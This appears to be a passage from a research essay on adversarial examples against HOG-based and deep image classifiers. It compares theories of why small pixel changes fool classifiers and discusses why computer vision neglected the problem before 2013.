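A HOG detector applies a simple classifier to fixed features. Besides the autoencoder experiment on digits, two other experiments tested a similar arrangement with learned features. In one, Szegedy and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise cars from features that a very large network had learned from unlabelled YouTube images, without adjusting the features for the task. Small changes to the pixels made the classifier miss cars it had recognised before.

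Biggio and Roli describe an attack on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. The system used a linear SVM on features from a deep network to distinguish 28 objects. As the researchers allowed larger changes, the altered pictures' features became indistinguishable from those of another object, although the pictures still looked nothing like it. Biggio and Roli concluded that no classifier applied to those features could solve the problem, and that the features had to change.

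Whether HOG is as fragile as the features deep networks learn depends on how it responds to small changes in the image, and the main explanations of adversarial examples imply different answers.

### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, too rare to appear in ordinary test data but so densely scattered that every image has one nearby. A linear classifier can't have such pockets, because its boundary is flat, yet linear classifiers also failed on adversarially altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attributed adversarial examples to linearity, which lets many tiny changes to an image add up to a large change in the classifier's score.

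For a linear SVM on HOG, this explanation predicts that small, coordinated changes to the descriptor's 3,780 numbers would mislead the detector. It also predicts that separately trained detectors for the same object would fail on similar changes, because they learn similar weights. It does not predict how much the pixels would have to change to mislead the detector.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument does not account for the size of the score. More pixels allow a larger shift in the score, but they also make the score larger, so the image is no closer to the boundary in relative terms. They tested this on images of the digits 3 and 7, at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200, which is 51 times as many pixels. A linear SVM misclassified 2.7% of the unaltered images at both sizes.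 Making it misclassify 99% required a typical change of about 42 grey levels per pixel at the small size and 40 at the large one.

They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weigh the pixels of the right half equally. The most efficient attack therefore turns the black half white, and people would agree that the picture now belongs to the other class. A linear classifier with thousands of inputs can be safe, so HOG detectors are not necessarily fragile just because they are linear.

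The linear explanation accounts for the gap between adversarially chosen and random changes. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this gap grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

Tanay and Griffin argued that linear classifiers have a weaker kind of adversarial example. The changes that misled linear classifiers on digits were easy to see and resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, while the changes that misled a deep network on photographs looked like faint noise. But this comparison varies both the classifier and the pictures. On the same digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed about as large a change to mislead their most accurate linear classifier as to mislead their ordinary networks. Much of the difference may therefore come from the pictures.

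Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers' mistakes to test whether deep networks behave like linear classifiers. When a deep network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified a digit altered to fool the deep network, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the rate was 54.3%.

The same comparison would be useful for the HOG classifiers of 2026. If they tended to choose the same wrong classes as VGG16, general sensitivity to noise would be a less likely explanation for their errors. But Hsain and colleagues measured only accuracy and left analysis of which classes the systems confused to future work.

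### Boundaries close to the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary can separate two classes well and still pass very close to all the images. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for one class and -1 for the other, and the second is always 0. A classifier with weights of 1 and 0 has its boundary at a distance of 1 from every picture. If the weights are 1 and 100, every score stays the same, because the second number is 0, but the distance falls to 1/√(1² + 100²), or about 0.01. A change of slightly more than 0.01 in the second number can then flip the answer. Tanay and Griffin call this tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary.

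Tanay and colleagues deliberately tilted the decision boundary of a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s. The five resulting versions all misclassified 2.0% of ordinary test digits, but those with more tilt were easier to mislead.

Training can also tilt a boundary by accident. Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs on the digits with progressively weaker penalties on large weights, and found that the angle between the SVM's weights and the line from the average 3 to the average 7 grew from about 4 degrees to 83. With the weakest penalties, the SVM overfitted, and the changes that made it misclassify digits were small and looked like random noise. They suspected that something similar happens in deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on this idea and conjectures that training on adversarial examples helps by removing the tilt.

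The penalty protected the SVM only when it applied to the pixels directly. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel before training according to how much it varied across the dataset, the SVM misclassified only 1.2% of test digits, but the angle was about 86 degrees. With a similar rescaling of combinations of pixels, called PCA whitening, a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to make it misclassify a digit. The rescaling magnified inputs that hardly vary, so a modest weight on a rescaled input was equivalent to a very large weight on the original pixels.

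HOG's contrast normalisation also magnifies faint differences, so the usual penalty on an SVM's weights may do little to protect a HOG detector against changes to the pixels. The comparison is loose, because HOG scales each block by its own contrast instead of applying the same scaling to every picture. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a layer using this type of normalisation, which divides a list c by √(‖c‖² + δ) for a small constant δ, can magnify a change in c by a factor of at most 1/√δ, or 100 when δ = 0.0001. They noted that a high limit shows only that large effects are possible.

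The cases described so far don't test this prediction. A test would require training HOG detectors with different penalties and finding the smallest pixel change that makes each one misclassify an image. The 2026 results suggest that overfitting is not the whole explanation, because the linear SVM was fragile even though it had hardly memorised its training pictures. Either tilting caused by normalisation or sensitivity to noise could explain this without overfitting.

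Overfitting also does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that if classifiers had each overfitted to their own training data, there would be no reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

### Classes that lie close together

Fawzi and colleagues attributed the weakness to classifiers that are too inflexible for the task. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes and no constant term, they proved that

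average distance to the boundary ≤ ½ × distance between the class averages + 2MR,

where M is the largest possible length of an image, treated as a list of numbers, and R is the error rate. If the two average images are close together, any accurate linear classifier must therefore be easy to mislead, however one trains it.

In one example, each picture contains a single line, either vertical or horizontal, and the pictures with a vertical line are slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier on the pixels can separate the classes perfectly, but only by using the brightness, so a tiny change in brightness can fool it. A quadratic classifier, which uses products of pairs of pixels, can detect the direction of the line. For pictures of 2 by 2 pixels with a brightness offset of 0.05, fooling the best linear classifier requires a change of length 0.1, compared with 0.71 for the quadratic one.

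This example favours HOG, which ignores overall brightness and measures the direction of edges. In Bristow and Lucey's simplified version of HOG, a linear classifier on the descriptor is a quadratic classifier on the pixels. So if the explanation is right, HOG should make a linear classifier harder to mislead.

However, the normalisation may bring the weakness back. In a larger picture with one vertical line, most blocks are blank. An attacker could fill them with faint horizontal stripes two pixels high, which normalisation would magnify until they outweighed the line. HOG would then have replaced brightness with another fragile clue.

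Fawzi and colleagues' experiments with SVMs trained on pixels also give mixed support to the idea that flexibility helps. They scaled every image to length 1 and measured the average change needed to flip the classifier's output.

| Classifier | 4s and 5s: test error | 4s and 5s: change needed | Aeroplanes and cars: test error | Aeroplanes and cars: change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
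| Quadratic SVM | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic SVM | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Most flexible kernel SVM | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance from an image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. The more flexible classifiers were more accurate and harder to mislead on digits, but on photographs the quadratic SVM was no harder to mislead than the linear one. The theoretical limit for quadratic classifiers on these photographs was about 0.87, far above the 0.03 measured, so a high limit does not guarantee that a classifier is hard to mislead.

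The linear SVM's result also helps explain why Fawzi and colleagues found that barely visible changes made it misclassify digits, whereas Tanay and Griffin found that the changes had to be clearly visible. Fawzi and colleagues had shifted each digit by a small random amount, which blurs the class averages and may bring them closer together. HOG tolerates small shifts, which is another reason to expect it to help. But applying the limit to HOG requires measuring distances between descriptors, and a small change to the pixels can move a descriptor a long way.

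### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that help predict the class but can be reversed by a small change. They altered pictures slightly so that a network would assign them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the changes must have contained real information about the classes. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists this idea alongside linearity as an explanation of transfer, since different classifiers can learn to use the same patterns.

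The brightness difference in Fawzi and colleagues' line pictures is a simple example of such a pattern. A classifier on HOG can use only the patterns that HOG preserves. It can't use overall brightness or one-pixel stripes, but it can use faint edges, which normalisation strengthens. According to this explanation, attacks designed for a network should partly transfer to HOG classifiers, insofar as they alter edges that help identify the class.

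Hsain and colleagues similarly argued from their 2026 results that the attacks exploit the edges in the image rather than the boundary of a particular model, and called adversarial vulnerability "a fundamental property of image classification systems". One experiment without a noise control is too little evidence for such a general claim. In the same year, Yadav and colleagues tested kernel machines that often resisted attacks much better than ordinary networks, which also shows that the degree of vulnerability depends heavily on the classifier. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) is closer to Goodfellow and colleagues' view, linking transfer to how well a change aligns with a model's weights and to the model's complexity.

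Repeating the relabelling experiment with HOG would help decide between these interpretations. Researchers could alter each picture so that a network assigns it to a randomly chosen wrong class, label it with that class, and train a linear SVM on the HOG descriptors. If the SVM did better than chance on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures, the changes that mislead the network would have to contain class information that HOG preserves, because random noise could not produce that result.

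## Why computer vision did not treat the problem as central before 2013

Researchers had worked out how to attack linear classifiers by 2004, a year before Dalal and Triggs combined HOG with a linear SVM. Yet nobody seems to have published a pixel attack on such a detector while it was the standard tool. People rarely write down why they did not study something, so any explanation has to combine what vision researchers measured and complained about at the time with what others said after 2013, most of whom worked on deep networks.

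### Ordinary mistakes were common

One explanation is that vision systems made so many mistakes that nobody was surprised when someone could provoke another mistake. In *Breaking things is easy*, Papernot and Goodfellow (2016) wrote that until a few years earlier machine learning "simply did not work very well" on tasks such as recognising objects, so failure was the rule. Goodfellow (2018) added in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that most researchers therefore had no interest in adversarial examples.

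These systems often failed. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) reported in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that the DPM's average precision on the 2010 PASCAL test was 33.4%, averaged over 20 kinds of object. It did best on bicycles, at 53.8%, and worst on potted plants, at 10.8%. It scored 47.7% on people and 17.2% on chairs. Average precision falls both when a detector misses objects and when it ranks false alarms above real ones, so 33.4% does not mean that the detector was right a third of the time. Girshick and colleagues also described progress between 2010 and 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining existing systems.

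In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, each program picked five of a thousand categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among them. The winners' error rates up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner's error | Work on misleading image systems |
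|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Failed repetition of the first SIFT attack, then stronger attacks |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Different images with matching HOG representations |
| 2012 | 16.4% | SIFT attack that turns keypoints |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Gradient attack on digits; adversarial examples in deep networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | FGSM |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Linear classifier misled on photographs |
| 2017 | 2.25% | PGD |

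The deep network now called AlexNet won in 2012. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

With an error rate of about a quarter on ImageNet, mistakes were common enough to occupy researchers who wanted better detectors. Vondrick and colleagues complained that their field often could not explain why a detector failed on unaltered photographs. Some people blamed the features, others the training set or the learning algorithm. These problems plausibly left researchers with little interest in altered photographs, though this is an inference.

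Tasks on which hand-crafted systems were very accurate are a better test of the explanation. When the HOG detector separated people from background almost perfectly on the MIT pictures in 2005, Dalal and Triggs collected harder pictures rather than looking for small changes that would make it fail on the easy ones. The image search system in Rennes found the original of every altered picture in the 2010 test, and researchers then designed attacks on it. Only image search had an obvious opponent, the person trying to pass off a pirated picture. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that having an opponent mattered at least as much as accuracy.

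Attackers also have less reason to engineer mistakes when a classifier already makes many. Goodfellow pointed out that an attacker can look for a single input that a system gets wrong and then send it repeatedly. If a classifier gets one ordinary picture in four wrong, an attacker who has no particular picture in mind needs about four tries to find a misclassified one, without changing any pixels.

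### Robustness to a list of distortions

When vision researchers studied altered images, they mostly studied changes produced by cameras, lighting and file formats. Mikolajczyk and Schmid (2005), in *A Performance Evaluation of Local Descriptors*, compared ten descriptors by how well they matched two pictures of the same scene under different viewing conditions. They wanted a descriptor to distinguish one place from another while tolerating these changes and small errors in locating keypoints. Descriptors based on SIFT did best. A similar comparison of keypoint detectors, also from 2005, varied viewpoint, size, lighting, focus and compression, and researchers were still using its test pictures in 2012.

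In image search, Do and colleagues used 49 ordinary distortions for comparison in 2010, all taken from Stirmark, a standard test program. They called these distortions "attacks", as was usual in their field, although rotating or cropping a picture requires no knowledge of the system that will examine it. A system could therefore withstand dozens of "attacks" without being tested against an opponent.

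The two kinds of test measure different things. If t₁ to t₄₉ are the standard distortions, a robustness test measures

average accuracy on t₁(x), t₂(x), …, t₄₉(x),

taken over many pictures x. A security test measures

the share of pictures x for which no permitted change r makes the system fail on x + r.

Suppose an attacker can only raise each pixel by one grey level, lower it by one, or leave it alone. A pedestrian window of 8,192 pixels then has 3⁸¹⁹² possible versions, a number with more than 3,900 digits, so a list of 49 distortions covers almost none of them.

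The Rennes group drew this distinction at the time. Do and colleagues wrote that researchers had mostly evaluated the robustness of image search and that "very few works investigate their security level". By security they meant resistance to an attacker who has studied a particular system and targets its weak points. *Challenging the Security of CBIR Systems* (2010), another of the group's papers, observed that many search systems could detect pirated pictures despite severe modifications, but that none addressed piracy from a security perspective. Two years later, *Security-Oriented Picture-In-Picture Visual Modifications* criticised the usual tests because their distortions were "completely independent" of the system under test.

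Even the first proposal for a secure SIFT partly kept the habit of testing robustness instead of security. Hsu and colleagues protected keypoints with a secret key, then checked that the protected version still worked by running it on 1,940 pictures altered with Stirmark.

Furon, a member of the Rennes group, described the same mistake in *SAIDA*, a 2021 presentation. He wrote that "robustness gives a false sense of security", and that he had seen this in digital watermarking and image search before it appeared in machine learning. A watermark is a mark hidden in a picture and meant to survive copying, so watermark designers had to think about people trying to remove it. Researchers in perceptual hashing borrowed their methods, and *On security threats for robust perceptual hashing* lists robustness, accuracy and security as separate requirements. The idea of a worst-case test was therefore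 available in fields close to computer vision.

This explanation has the best support from the period, because the Rennes papers criticised the standard tests while people were still using them. Those papers were about image search, however. For HOG detectors, the only evidence is that developers reported ordinary accuracy and no worst-case tests.

### Contests without an opponent

The main contests had the same limitation. ImageNet scored every team on the same held-out photographs, which nobody had chosen after studying a particular entry, and PASCAL also used ordinary photographs. Such a score estimates how often a system will be wrong on similar photographs. The tests contained no images altered to exploit a particular system, so the scores did not measure how easy such images were to make.

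Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, traced the omission to an assumption throughout machine learning that the environment is benign. Developers expected the inputs a system received in use to come from the same source as its training data, and they measured progress partly by results on standard datasets. Papernot and Goodfellow had written in 2016 that most machine learning had assumed "there is no opponent".

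In pedestrian detection, the people in the pictures had no reason to avoid a detector meant to protect them, but some image classifiers did have opponents. *Wild Patterns* recounts how spammers began in 2005 to put their text in attached pictures, where filters that read only the message body could not detect it. Filter developers responded by recording known spam pictures and extracting the text from new ones. Spammers then covered the text with random noise, until their pictures resembled the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Researchers next trained classifiers on simple visual features of the pictures, and the volume of picture spam later declined.

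While HOG was becoming the standard descriptor for detecting objects, other researchers were training classifiers on visual features to resist spammers who kept changing their images. The changes were visible, and the spammers found them without computing gradients. Still, the episode suggests that people at the time could imagine an opponent for an image classifier, but vision researchers were working on different problems.

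### Gradients that nobody needed

A developer can train a HOG detector without knowing how its score depends on the pixels, because the SVM learns its weights from the computed descriptors alone. A neural network also learns its features, so training has to compute how the error depends on the values in every layer. An attacker can extend this calculation past the first layer to get the gradient with respect to the pixels, with almost no extra computation.

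Chiu and Fritz reported in 2015 that earlier researchers had usually treated HOG as non-differentiable in optimisation problems. Vondrick and colleagues gave a similar reason for not inverting features directly, writing that feature functions are "often not convex nor differentiable". Treating HOG this way was more a habit than a mathematical necessity, because HOG has a gradient almost everywhere. Chiu and Fritz found this unsurprising, since designers want visual features to vary smoothly when an image changes slightly.

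Without a formula for the gradient, researchers had to estimate it with one HOG computation per pixel, which was slow. If one HOG computation for a pedestrian window took a hundredth of a second, a gradient would take about 82 seconds and a 50-step attack a little over an hour. Attacking 64 windows, the number of photographs Szegedy and colleagues used for their AlexNet average, would have taken one processor about three days. Because changing a pixel affects only the nearby cells, a program that recomputed only those cells would have been faster.

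To see how good an inversion could get, Vondrick and colleagues ran a program that drew triangles of random size, position and brightness and kept only those that brought the image's descriptor closer to the target. The program needed no gradient and took a few days for one picture, but it recovered finer detail than their main method. Misleading a detector should be easier than matching a whole descriptor, so slow computation might have prevented a large study, but probably not a demonstration on a few images.

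The computation needed for gradients explains even less in the case of classifiers that work on raw pixels. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its weights, so Karpathy's demonstration on photographs would have needed no special technique ten years earlier. Neural networks also have gradients that are quick to compute, and Girshick and colleagues recount that convolutional networks were in heavy use in the 1990s, before support vector machines displaced them. The small digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked had two hidden layers of a type already standard by then. Researchers could have run much the same experiment on digits many years earlier, and it is not clear why they did not.

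The problem may have received little attention partly because nobody expected tiny changes to a picture to fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues noted that arguments for deep networks had assumed a network would give nearly identical pictures the same label. They thought this assumption was usually valid in computer vision, because a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. Chiu and Fritz's remark that designers want features to vary smoothly reflects a similar expectation about hand-crafted descriptors. A researcher with this expectation would have had little reason to use three days of computing time to test it.

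### Separate literatures

The early findings appeared in venues that few people would have read together. Dalvi and colleagues presented their spam attacks at a data-mining conference, the Rennes group published mostly at multimedia and signal-processing conferences, and Tatu and colleagues presented their HOG results at a computer vision workshop. The groups also used different terms, such as evasion, concealment and metameric classes, so a search for one group's term would not have found the others' work.

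The citations suggest that researchers were slow to connect some of this work. The 2015 journal version of the HOG inversion study cites both Tatu and colleagues and a 2012 paper by Biggio and others on security failures in learning systems, in a single sentence about the uses of visualising features. By then Mahendran and Vedaldi had also compared the 2011 HOG result with the adversarial examples of deep networks. Yet in 2020 Riba and colleagues cited only one earlier attack on local feature matching, although the Rennes group had published several.

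Citations are an uncertain guide to what researchers knew. They leave out work they have read, especially when space is short, and cite work they found only after finishing an experiment. A 2015 citation therefore does not prove that anyone in vision knew of the security research in 2010. Scattered publication can explain why vision researchers overlooked a particular attack, but it does not explain why they did not devise one themselves, as Szegedy and colleagues later did without citing the security work.

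Some researchers did study the subject. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues questioned whether machine learning was suitable at all for settings with an opponent, and sorted the possible attacks into types, according to *Wild Patterns*. The 2007 workshop at NIPS led to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. Another workshop followed at Dagstuhl in Germany in 2013, and AISec, a regular workshop on artificial intelligence and security, held its tenth meeting in 2017. Evasion was a central problem for these researchers throughout the years when HOG was popular. Papernot and Goodfellow's account, in which machine learning had to work well before anyone cared about breaking it, fits object recognition better than spam filtering.

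### How convincing the early attacks were

In 2012, a vision researcher who had read all of this work might still have seen little cause for alarm. The successful SIFT attacks exploited keypoints, which HOG does not have, and the matching HOG representations of 2011 depended on patches that barely overlapped. None of these studies showed that a small change could make a good object detector fail.

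Under those conditions it was reasonable to work first on the DPM's ordinary errors, such as reporting cars in sea water, because they needed fixing whether or not anyone attacked the detector. The neglect is harder to defend in image search. *Challenging the Security of CBIR Systems* describes image search systems as already in common use against piracy, and *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* called the security of SIFT "still largely unexplored" in 2010, six years after Lowe's main paper on the method.

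The evidence may also have been weak because the problem was neglected. Few people tried to attack hand-crafted features, so few strong attacks appeared, which gave others little reason to try. Researchers also tend not to publish failures, so if someone tried to mislead a HOG detector with small changes in 2008 and gave up, no paper would show it. The gradient search that Vondrick and colleagues abandoned is on record only because they compared their own method with it.

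### What deep networks changed

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples while studying how neural networks work, rather than security. The first half of their paper examines whether individual units in a network stand for recognisable things, such as a stroke in a digit, and finds that random combinations of units do so equally well. The second half examines how stable the network's outputs are. Tatu and colleagues had also started by asking what a representation captures, so the discovery did not require an interest in attackers. The important difference was that Szegedy and colleagues went on to attack working classifiers.

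The result was also harder to dismiss in a deep network, because the field cared more about an unexplained failure in the best available features than about one in a method that had stopped improving. Girshick and colleagues raised the average precision on the 2010 PASCAL test from 33.4%, the score of the HOG-based DPM, to 53.7% by taking features from a deep network. They still used a linear SVM to make the final decision for each kind of object.

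The size of the change to the image seems to have mattered most at first. Goodfellow, who worked on Szegedy's 2013 paper, recalled in 2018 that deep-learning researchers began to pay attention when it showed that even imperceptible changes could reliably cause mistakes. A classifier's error is harder to excuse when the picture has changed by only one or two grey levels than when it is visibly damaged.

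The subject then became easy to enter because gradients took little computation. Szegedy and colleagues had used a fairly slow optimisation method, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the computation it required had made it hard to experiment widely with training on adversarial examples. FGSM needed only one gradient per picture, which any program for training networks could already compute. A newcomer could download a network and attack it the same day, but would have had to work out HOG's derivatives before attacking it in the same way.

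Training on adversarial examples could also improve accuracy, one of the field's usual aims, so it appealed to people with no interest in security. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small digit network partly on adversarial examples and brought its error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a large maxout network misclassified 1.14% of digits after ordinary training and 0.78% on average after training with FGSM. These gains were small, and the task was easy.

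Deployment is a weaker explanation for the early interest. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot argued in 2018 that protection was becoming more important as machine learning spread to uses where someone has an incentive to interfere, such as self-driving cars and malware detection. But image search had been used against pirates since at least 2010 without drawing many vision researchers to the subject. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow also said that the attacks most researchers studied, in which each pixel may change only slightly, were "not a current, applied security problem". He valued them as a clear and difficult problem for basic research. Concern about deployed systems may have helped justify the work, but it does not explain why so much of it focused on invisible changes.

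### What the dates can settle

Goodfellow linked the new interest to machine learning reaching human-level performance on several tests in about 2013. On ImageNet this happened later, in February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. The human figure came from one trained person who labelled 1,500 pictures, so its sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points, more than the difference between the two results. The paper warned that its result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

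Szegedy found adversarial examples well before networks matched human accuracy. Goodfellow's earliest written record of the finding is an e-mail from 2012, when the best ImageNet entry was still wrong on about one picture in six. Human-level accuracy was therefore not necessary for finding adversarial examples or being surprised by them. It fits the later growth of the subject better. *Wild Patterns*, written in 2017, counted more than 150 papers on countering such attacks in the two years just after networks had matched the human score.

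Even that match in time is ambiguous, because all research on deep networks was growing. The ImageNet competition had 21 teams in its first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014, and nearly all the later teams used convolutional networks. Almost any puzzling property of these networks would have attracted more papers in 2016 than in 2012. Separating the effect of accuracy from that of popularity would require a method that became accurate without becoming popular, or popular without becoming accurate, and there is no clear example in computer vision from those years.

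The dates also suggest that the missing gradient was not the main obstacle to attacking HOG. Usable gradients appeared in 2014 and 2015, but few attacks on HOG detectors followed. However, most researchers had moved to networks by then, so the lack of a gradient may still have mattered while HOG was the standard descriptor. The dates cannot show whether a convincing attack in 2010 would have changed what vision researchers worked on, or whether they would have treated it as one more fault in detectors that already had many.
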